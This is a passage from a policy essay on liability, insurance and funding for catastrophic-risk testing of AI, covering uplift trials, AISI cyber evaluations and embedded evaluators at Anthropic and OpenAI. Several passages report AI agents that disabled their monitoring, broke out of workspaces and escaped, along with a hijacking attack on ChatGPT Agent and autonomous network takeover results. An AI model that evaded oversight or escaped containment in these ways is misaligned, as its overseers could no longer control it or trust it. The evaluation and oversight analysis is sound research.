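If private insurers won't price catastrophic risk, legislators or courts could try to make developers pay in other ways. Several proposals try to address the judgment-proof problem.

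Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should use accidents small enough for a company to pay for. When an AI system causes a modest accident that suggests it could have caused an uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The idea works like this:

1. A developer releases a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $1 million.
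2. The same weakness has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a minor accident.
3. If the minor accident happens, the court divides the expected harm by the chance of the accident: $1 million ÷ 0.001 = $1 billion. It adds that sum to the ordinary damages.
4. Before release, the developer expects to pay 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million, the full social cost of the risk.

A developer that expects to lose such a case would now pay $500,000 for a test that removes the weakness. A deployer would pay for it only if courts applied the same rule to deployers.

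Weil's proposal would make developers pay damages after a warning and before a disaster, which is a good answer to the objection that liability pays only after the event. But Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the proposal would stretch punitive damages beyond anything courts have done and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects courts' estimates to be erratic, so a developer might do better to invest in lawyers than in safety.

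Trout's most serious objection is that some uninsurable risks may not produce minor accidents. Rogue agents cause many small incidents, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen may cause no incidents until somebody succeeds. Even with agents, a developer could suppress the embarrassing accidents without making a disaster less likely.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a bankrupt developer can't pay all it owes, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. He bases this on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers cover a failed competitor's debts. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

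In the running example, a developer worth $800 billion with a 50 per cent chance of liability valued the weapons test at $400,000. A $1 trillion disaster would leave $200 billion unpaid. If four rivals had to cover that, the test would be worth

0.000001 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $100,000

to them jointly. The industry as a whole would then value the test at exactly its $500,000 price. Under this scheme the likely buyer is a group of developers acting together, and Friedman does expect them to agree on common safety practices and outside audits. Each rival would contribute only $25,000, so somebody would have to organise the collection.

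A developer might be more reckless if competitors pay for its mistakes. Friedman would therefore make the developer at fault spend everything it has first, so that its own incentive to be careful stays the same. He adds that if rivals still fear recklessness, they will watch each other more closely. His argument seems right about the financial incentives, but competitors may judge one another poorly because each would like to see the others delayed.

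The scheme also does nothing about the 50 per cent. Friedman acknowledges that rivals have little to fear if courts rarely find any developer liable.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout's 2024 proposal avoids the courts. Developers would have to join a government insurance programme before training any model above a set amount of computing power. It would run roughly as follows:

1. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
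2. Each year it asks experts, including the developers, how likely those disasters are at different levels of computing power.
3. It pays more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. If 30 per cent of experts give an answer that they predicted only 15 per cent would give, the answer scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69. An answer exactly as common as predicted scores zero. This method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, makes honesty the best policy for each expert who expects most others to be honest.
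4. The agency turns the estimates into a fee for each training run.
5. The fees help pay for safety research, with public money topping up the projects that attract the most separate contributors.

Suppose the experts estimate that a model has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer's fee would be $2 million. If a $500,000 test and the precautions that followed brought their estimate down to one in a million, the developer would save $1 million on the fee, so it would buy the test and make sure the experts heard about it. Because the fee is due before training, the developer has this incentive to test even for disasters that would leave nobody to sue.

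The fee encourages testing only if it depends on the test results. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, but also mentions individual fees. A fee based only on computing power would be lower for smaller models, but not for better-tested ones. Trout finds the same fault in American nuclear power, where the government set fees by multiplying a plant's maximum output by a fixed number, so operators saved nothing on fees by running their plants more carefully.

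### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual model for such schemes because private insurers wouldn't cover reactors on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added federal backing, and Congress has extended it to 2065. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants governments to require AI companies to carry similar liability insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory cover for certain applications, which could also apply to deployers.

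The precedent is most useful as evidence that insurers can price AI disasters without a history of losses. Early nuclear insurers had almost no such history. They estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while the estimate in a government report of the time was one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, those rates mean one incident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. According to Trout, the insurers had the right order of magnitude. He adds that AI is easier to study than a reactor because anyone can attack a live AI system quite cheaply and see what happens.

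I am only partly persuaded by this. Testing with cheap attacks measures how often a system makes common errors, but a weapons disaster depends just as much on who is attempting it and what materials they can get. CSIS also points out that the nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known addresses under a single regulator. AI models, by contrast, are easier to copy and move.

In his later article Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. It would inspect its members and could buy one test for all of them. If developers didn't form one, the government could require them to buy catastrophe insurance from a joint pool. The nuclear power industry uses both arrangements.

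Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars of insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that liability insurers would reduce AI risks at all. The history of cyber insurance partly supports them. Trout himself describes insurers who sent in lawyers after a breach to stop investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, because the findings might prove negligence. CSIS says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, though it also credits underwriters with deciding what corporate security looked like. CSIS's two claims can both be true if insurers demanded precautions without checking that customers took them.

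Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require proven measures such as multi-factor authentication. He argues that even crude premiums based on a company's size would discourage reckless growth. They may, but testing would not lower a premium that depends only on size. Premiums would reward testing only if insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one.

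### California against OpenAI

All these proposals assume that someone can hold a developer responsible, and a case in San Francisco may show how far existing law already allows this. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

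The case avoids one of the obstacles in the economic theory, because a state can sue on behalf of scattered members of the public. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office nearly states the externality argument outright when it says the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

The fines in California's suit against OpenAI look small. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, less than half the price of the weapons test in the examples. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The state's other demands matter more. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes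 After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question. According to Bonk, the state would also require monitoring and secure test environments.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If he wins on that ground, developers will have a stronger reason to contain the models they test. But because the harm came from a test, a victory could also make developers warier of running dangerous tests.

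A company's own safety findings can also be used against it. The Associated Press says the complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint also attacks OpenAI for a lack of transparency, but a developer's lawyers could see the use of those reports as a reason to publish less. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers might use a safety problem reported inside a company to deny its directors cover. That threat would make executives take such reports seriously, but it might also make them prefer not to receive any.

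The suit doesn't target the companies that pay to use OpenAI's models, so whatever the court decides, a bank's chance of being held liable for a catastrophe will probably stay about the same.

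## What experiments show about the cost and difficulty of these tests

Suppose the bank's directors decide to pay for a weapons test anyway, out of public spirit. The example has assumed that a competent firm would sell them one for $500,000. Researchers who have run such tests say the work is slower and more expensive than the example assumes, and that it depends heavily on the developers' goodwill.

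### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

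In the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Staff trained them in safety and in using AI, but gave them no instructions for the tasks. The judges didn't know which group had produced each sample. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed the three core tasks.

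Only nine people completed the task: 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The uplift ratio, U, was therefore 0.79, meaning the group with AI succeeded slightly less often. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI group did look a little better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible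 interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, although it uses much more of the data.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### What nine successes can't settle

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. It depends heavily on how common success is, which almost everybody overestimated. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the result before it was known, including 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

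| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption behind the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The design assumed about 14 successes in one group and 31 in the other. The actual numbers were five and four, so small that chance can reverse the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8 per cent and U would have been about 1.2.

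A standard formula shows how many people a trial needs for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect, using the same one-sided test at the 5 per cent level that the team planned:

(people per group) ≈ 8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without AI and q is the rate with it. The design's assumptions give about 73 people per group, close to the team's target of 75. But if AI doubled the true rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, detecting the increase would take about 350 people per group, or 700 in all. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

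The outcomes that matter most require even larger trials. By the same formula, a trial would need roughly 3,200 people per group to detect the rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 in the earlier example. No bank will run a laboratory trial with 6,400 novices, and no developer has run one.

### A result about last year's models

OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the researchers added it for the participants' last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the final session.

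A later reanalysis suggests that the delay matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities in biology, read the participants' chats and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for one core task. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. Lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle, because the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

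Nobody has repeated the trial with those newer models. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected a repeat in 2026 to have a success rate of only 7 per cent with AI, but they made that prediction before the reanalysis appeared. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the original result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 and nine raised it. The lower estimates may have rested partly on errors that developers have since fixed.

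A cheaper test would have given the bank an alarming answer instead of a reassuring one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the computer-based study mentioned earlier, found that AI made novices about four times as accurate. It needed only 57 novices and no laboratory.

### Ten attacks on a simulated company

Tests of hacking ability avoid some of these difficulties because they need no human subjects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

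With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. As in the laboratory trial, counting the steps completed gives a clearer picture than counting full successes.

The simulated network had no defenders working to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems that it already has access to. AISI can't say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, which is presumably what a bank would want to know.

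About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real. Both versions were called "Claude Mythos Preview", so a bank with a month-old report on the model would have had results for the older version.

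AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace it grows almost sixfold in a year, and the newest models were ahead of the trend. A deployer that tested annually would rely on an outdated result for much of each year.

### Staff, secrets, computers, time and access

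Money is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) published an account by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial. It cost $1.9 million, nearly four times the price in the running example. Two well-known sets of written biology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so adding another model would have been fairly cheap. The researcher thinks that the main shortage is of talented staff, especially people who can organise such a study, since it occupied a team of four for more than a year. (He was also encouraging readers to apply for jobs with the group that ran it.)

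Whether $1.9 million is good value depends on who is paying. Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage at 0.3 per cent. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, they raised it to 0.7 per cent. Taken literally, that is

0.004 × $1 trillion = $4 billion

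of additional expected harm. If the trial led to precautions that removed only a thousandth of it, they would be worth $4 million to society, about twice the trial's cost. They would be worth $800 to a bank with $20 billion to lose and a 1 per cent chance of liability. These figures are soft, because the middle half of the original forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

Some tests also require dangerous knowledge. Axios reported in July 2026 that a client had asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose its value for testing once the software's maker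 fixed it. A bank could afford this, but its regulators might question why it was stockpiling them.

The computing power for these tests can be cheap or very expensive. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for each attempt on its simulated network. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts would cost at most $10,000. The cost rises quickly with more attempts, longer tasks and more models, and some testers told Axios that large tests were becoming too expensive to build.

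Time is scarcer. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release but got four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. Outside testers commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice, and Axios found that some who used to have weeks now have days. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, not counting preparation, so a similar trial would not fit into such a schedule. METR's researcher suggests running trials about twice a year alongside the quicker tests, and tightening a model's safeguards later if the results are bad. That would work for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but not for one that anybody can download.

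The last input is a model without its safeguards, but a deployer usually rents one with them. In an evaluation of an OpenAI model, SecureBio found that two comparison models refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in some biology tests. If a model refuses 60 per cent of the questions and answers 80 per cent of the rest correctly, its raw score is 32 per cent, and the deployer would underestimate what it knows. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem because their models ran without filters, and they thank staff at all three developers for help with the trial.

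A bank can therefore pay for computers and for specialists, if it can find them, but it can't test a rented model before release or without safeguards unless the developer agrees. Even professional evaluators get this access only as a favour. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on [developers'] good side". Customers with special access also depend on the developer. OpenAI's terms for a biology programme require customers to have controls against insider threats and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and they allow OpenAI to suspend access without a refund at its sole discretion.

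There are two partial exceptions. A company that downloads an open-weight model can remove the safeguards itself and spend as long as it likes on testing. Hacking tests are also becoming easier for outsiders to run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers open infrastructure for simulating attacks and automatically checking the results. A large bank's security team could probably use it, although a rented model might refuse the tasks.

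### What the bank could do with a bad result

If the bank overcomes all this and learns that its model gives novices substantial help with a weapon, it can switch to another supplier, put a filter in front of the chatbot or take away some of the chatbot's tools. It can also decline to turn a model on. Renascence's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that administrators at business customers have to enable Astra, which OpenAI classes as a critical cybersecurity risk, before their staff can use it. But the bank can't retrain a closed model or withdraw it from anyone else.

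The earlier calculation generously assumed that the bank's own chatbot carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. Suppose instead that this is the risk from the model across all its users, that one in a thousand attackers would work through the bank's chatbot, and that 99 per cent of those it turned away would find the same help elsewhere. The bank's filter would then be worth

0.000001 × 0.001 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10

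to society. If the developer repaired the model in response to the same test, and attackers had no equally good rival to turn to, the benefit would be $1 million. So the most useful thing the bank could do with its result is send it to the developer, who may already know and may not agree that anything needs repairing. This is a better reason for the bank not to buy the test than the price is. Even a free test would be of little use to a buyer who can't act on the answer.

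The argument is weaker for an AI agent that the bank runs itself. If a test shows that the agent tends to break out of its assigned workspace, the bank can directly reduce the danger by restricting the agent's passwords and network connections. The bank can also repair a model it has retrained, or go back to the original.

For hacking, the bank can act on a test that someone else ran. After evaluating Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. That advice is free, and it would have been the same if the bank had paid for the evaluation.

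### Asking for proof instead

Instead of testing a model themselves, large customers could refuse to buy it until the developer proves that someone has tested it properly. This would avoid most of the obstacles above, since the developer already has access to the model, time to test it and the ability to fix it. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, including the European Union.

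Customers could base their questions on *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The standard covers what the tests measure, how testers ran them and how the results affected decisions. The experiments above also suggest asking whether the testers had a version without safeguards, how many days they had, and whether the version they tested is the one now on sale.

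Customers could put strong pressure on a developer by threatening to leave together. A hundred banks each paying $2 million a year would bring the developer $200 million, so a $1.9 million trial would be a small price for keeping them.

The banks might not carry out the threat. If a rival without proof were 1 per cent cheaper, each bank would save $20,000 a year by choosing it, a hundred times what the weapons test was worth to that bank. The developer could guess this and offer reassurances instead of proof. A government has more to lose, so its threat might be more convincing.

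Customers may also be unable to see the evidence from these tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, has proposed sorting the results of biological tests into those suitable for the public, those for trusted experts only and those that should stay private. This is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help somebody else build one, but it means a customer such as a bank is least likely to receive the most worrying results.

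An outside evaluator could read the restricted results and tell customers whether they support the developer's claims. In another report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that third-party assessments can help confirm such claims "in appropriate contexts". It would be much more sensible for a bank to request this kind of review than to commission its own uplift study. If enough large customers insisted on one, developers would probably disclose more. But they would have less reason to improve their tests unless the evaluator had enough time and access to notice a poor test, and was free to say so.

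## Who pays for catastrophic-risk testing now

Outside evaluators already read some developers' restricted results, but companies like the bank don't pay them to do it. METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, has the clearest public accounts and is funded by donations.

### METR's donations

In 2024 METR received $13.64 million, of which $13.60 million came from donations and the rest from investments, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It spent $8.2 million and earned nothing from selling services. On 14 August 2026, METR announced in *Updates* that donors had committed about $71 million in six months.

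The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. If they pay over three years, METR will have about $24 million a year, roughly three times what it spent in 2024. That is also more than it had asked for. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risks at companies and studying monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all.

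Money is probably no longer METR's main limit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, thought the problem was talent. Paying all 35 the top salary would cost $17.6 million a year, so $71 million would cover four years. But when developers are bidding for the same people, difficulty hiring is partly due to a lack of money. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an older forum post, Barnes blamed fundraising for some of METR's trouble with recruiting.

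METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AISI. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding collective that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. An earlier policy, described in Barnes's post, allowed such gifts from staff below the senior decision-makers if these made up less than half of METR's funding.

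METR still accepts free use of developers' models. A hundred attempts at AISI's simulated attack would use up to $100,000 worth of tokens, at the $10 per million assumed earlier. A developer could hurt METR much more by withdrawing access to its unreleased models, which METR can't buy anywhere, than by ending the free use.

### Donors with ties to developers

Other evaluators depend on fewer donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay from a newsletter about AI companies, traces much of the money to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its main funder is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to the essay, Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding in the field. Most of that went to other kinds of research, so the total is only an upper limit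 on what Coefficient Giving has spent on tests.

The funders have close personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices and consistently ranks Anthropic first.

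These ties don't show that anyone has slanted a result. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score more than once, and Anthropic may rank first because its practices are better. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced grants. (The essay is careless with sums. It calls a $37.8 billion pledge roughly seven times $336 million, when it is more than a hundred times as much.)

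In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, without naming recipients. If some of it reached evaluators, the founders would be paying for tests of their own company. METR's rule forbids it to take their money directly, but METR also receives grants from pooled funds, where each donor's share is presumably harder to trace.

Dependence on a few large gifts also makes income erratic. Redwood Research reported $10 million of revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. A large grant that arrives in one year and pays for several would produce this pattern. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million of assets left, enough for about two more years at that rate. It was still operating in 2026, when one of its staff and one of METR's spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

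SecureBio and Transluce, another research lab that tests AI models, are also nonprofits and rely heavily on grants. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which published *Frontier AI Auditing*, works on standards for audits but doesn't conduct audits itself. It told Fortune in January 2026 that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million.

Donors can give large amounts quickly. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI measures progress in AI generally, so little of the grant will go to testing for catastrophic risks.

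### Three governments

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest public tester. The government announced £100 million for its forerunner in 2023, and AISI has since put its own budget at about £66 million a year. That budget pays for research and grants as well as evaluations like those of Claude Mythos Preview.

The United States spends much less. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for three years of technical help, worth up to €9.08 million, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control, and says the contract provides a small part of its income.

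Publicly funded testers still depend on companies for access to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with both bodies as voluntary. Under them, CAISI has been testing the abilities of OpenAI's models in hacking, chemistry and biology for more than a year, and AISI has looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse.

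CAISI has also done work that is closer to enterprise testing. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. Its testers at first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

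Public money sometimes pays for finding product faults too. A bank whose staff used ChatGPT Agent would have wanted to know about this fault, and it benefited from the repair without paying. The public tester's budget is near $10 million, so each such exercise leaves less for weapons tests.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are third-party evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Amodei and Altman each promised in September 2026 to admit them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun doing so with METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

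NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

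Under METR's funding policy, donors pay the six salaries, while Anthropic supplies the desks and the hardware.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic holds back the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. It has also separated the team from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the six evaluators can't easily ask a colleague outside the team to check their reasoning.

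Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. It is setting up three tiers:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
3. They also have employee-like access, as METR does.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

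The evaluator with the least access works on biological weapons, where the developer's own losses overlap least with the public's. This fits the economic theory, but access may also be limited because the details could help someone build a weapon, or because the partnership is new.

The third evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced the deal in September, it promised Faculty access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. By October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early and more limited. Faculty is to attack models, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture both "expect to invest at least $1 billion" in this kind of work over five years.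 The wording does not specify whether that is a joint total or an amount for each company, or how much of it will pay for tests.

Critics of the METR deal have focused on the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will miss whatever they don't get to. Doubling the team would cost at most another $3 million a year in salaries, based on METR's top advertised rate. METR could afford that, so presumably it is hard to find the people.

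The other complaint is that Anthropic chooses its own examiners. Anthropic says examiners shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR easily meets those conditions, though Anthropic could still withdraw its access. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

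### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, the day California sued it. The table draws on ITPro, Mother Jones and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
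| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Versions of the model from that run, with its transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, with redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

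(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developer intends.)

Donors again pay for METR's share. Coverage of the other three deals has been about access and hardly at all about fees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles ordinary contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests Goodfire values its independence.

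Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions weaken its case.

A stricter rule applies to conversations. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing unverified claims as fact, but it also lets OpenAI delay or obscure an embarrassing discovery when the only evidence is what its employees remember.

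OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If other employees approach Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably discourage an engineer who wanted to report a manager.

Several safety researchers think these terms break Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, calls the promise an "awkward overpromise"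 that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

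Critics are right about the promise, since no employee works under Apollo's rules. But the arrangement is a large improvement on what came before. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six, Mother Jones reports, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a person's. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

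METR's new assessment is narrower than the one it proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. METR can still set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

All four assessments concern loss of control or the safeguards against it, and none is an uplift study. Developers have their own commercial reasons to find out whether their agents will escape, after agents escaped over the summer.

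### Firms whose customers are developers

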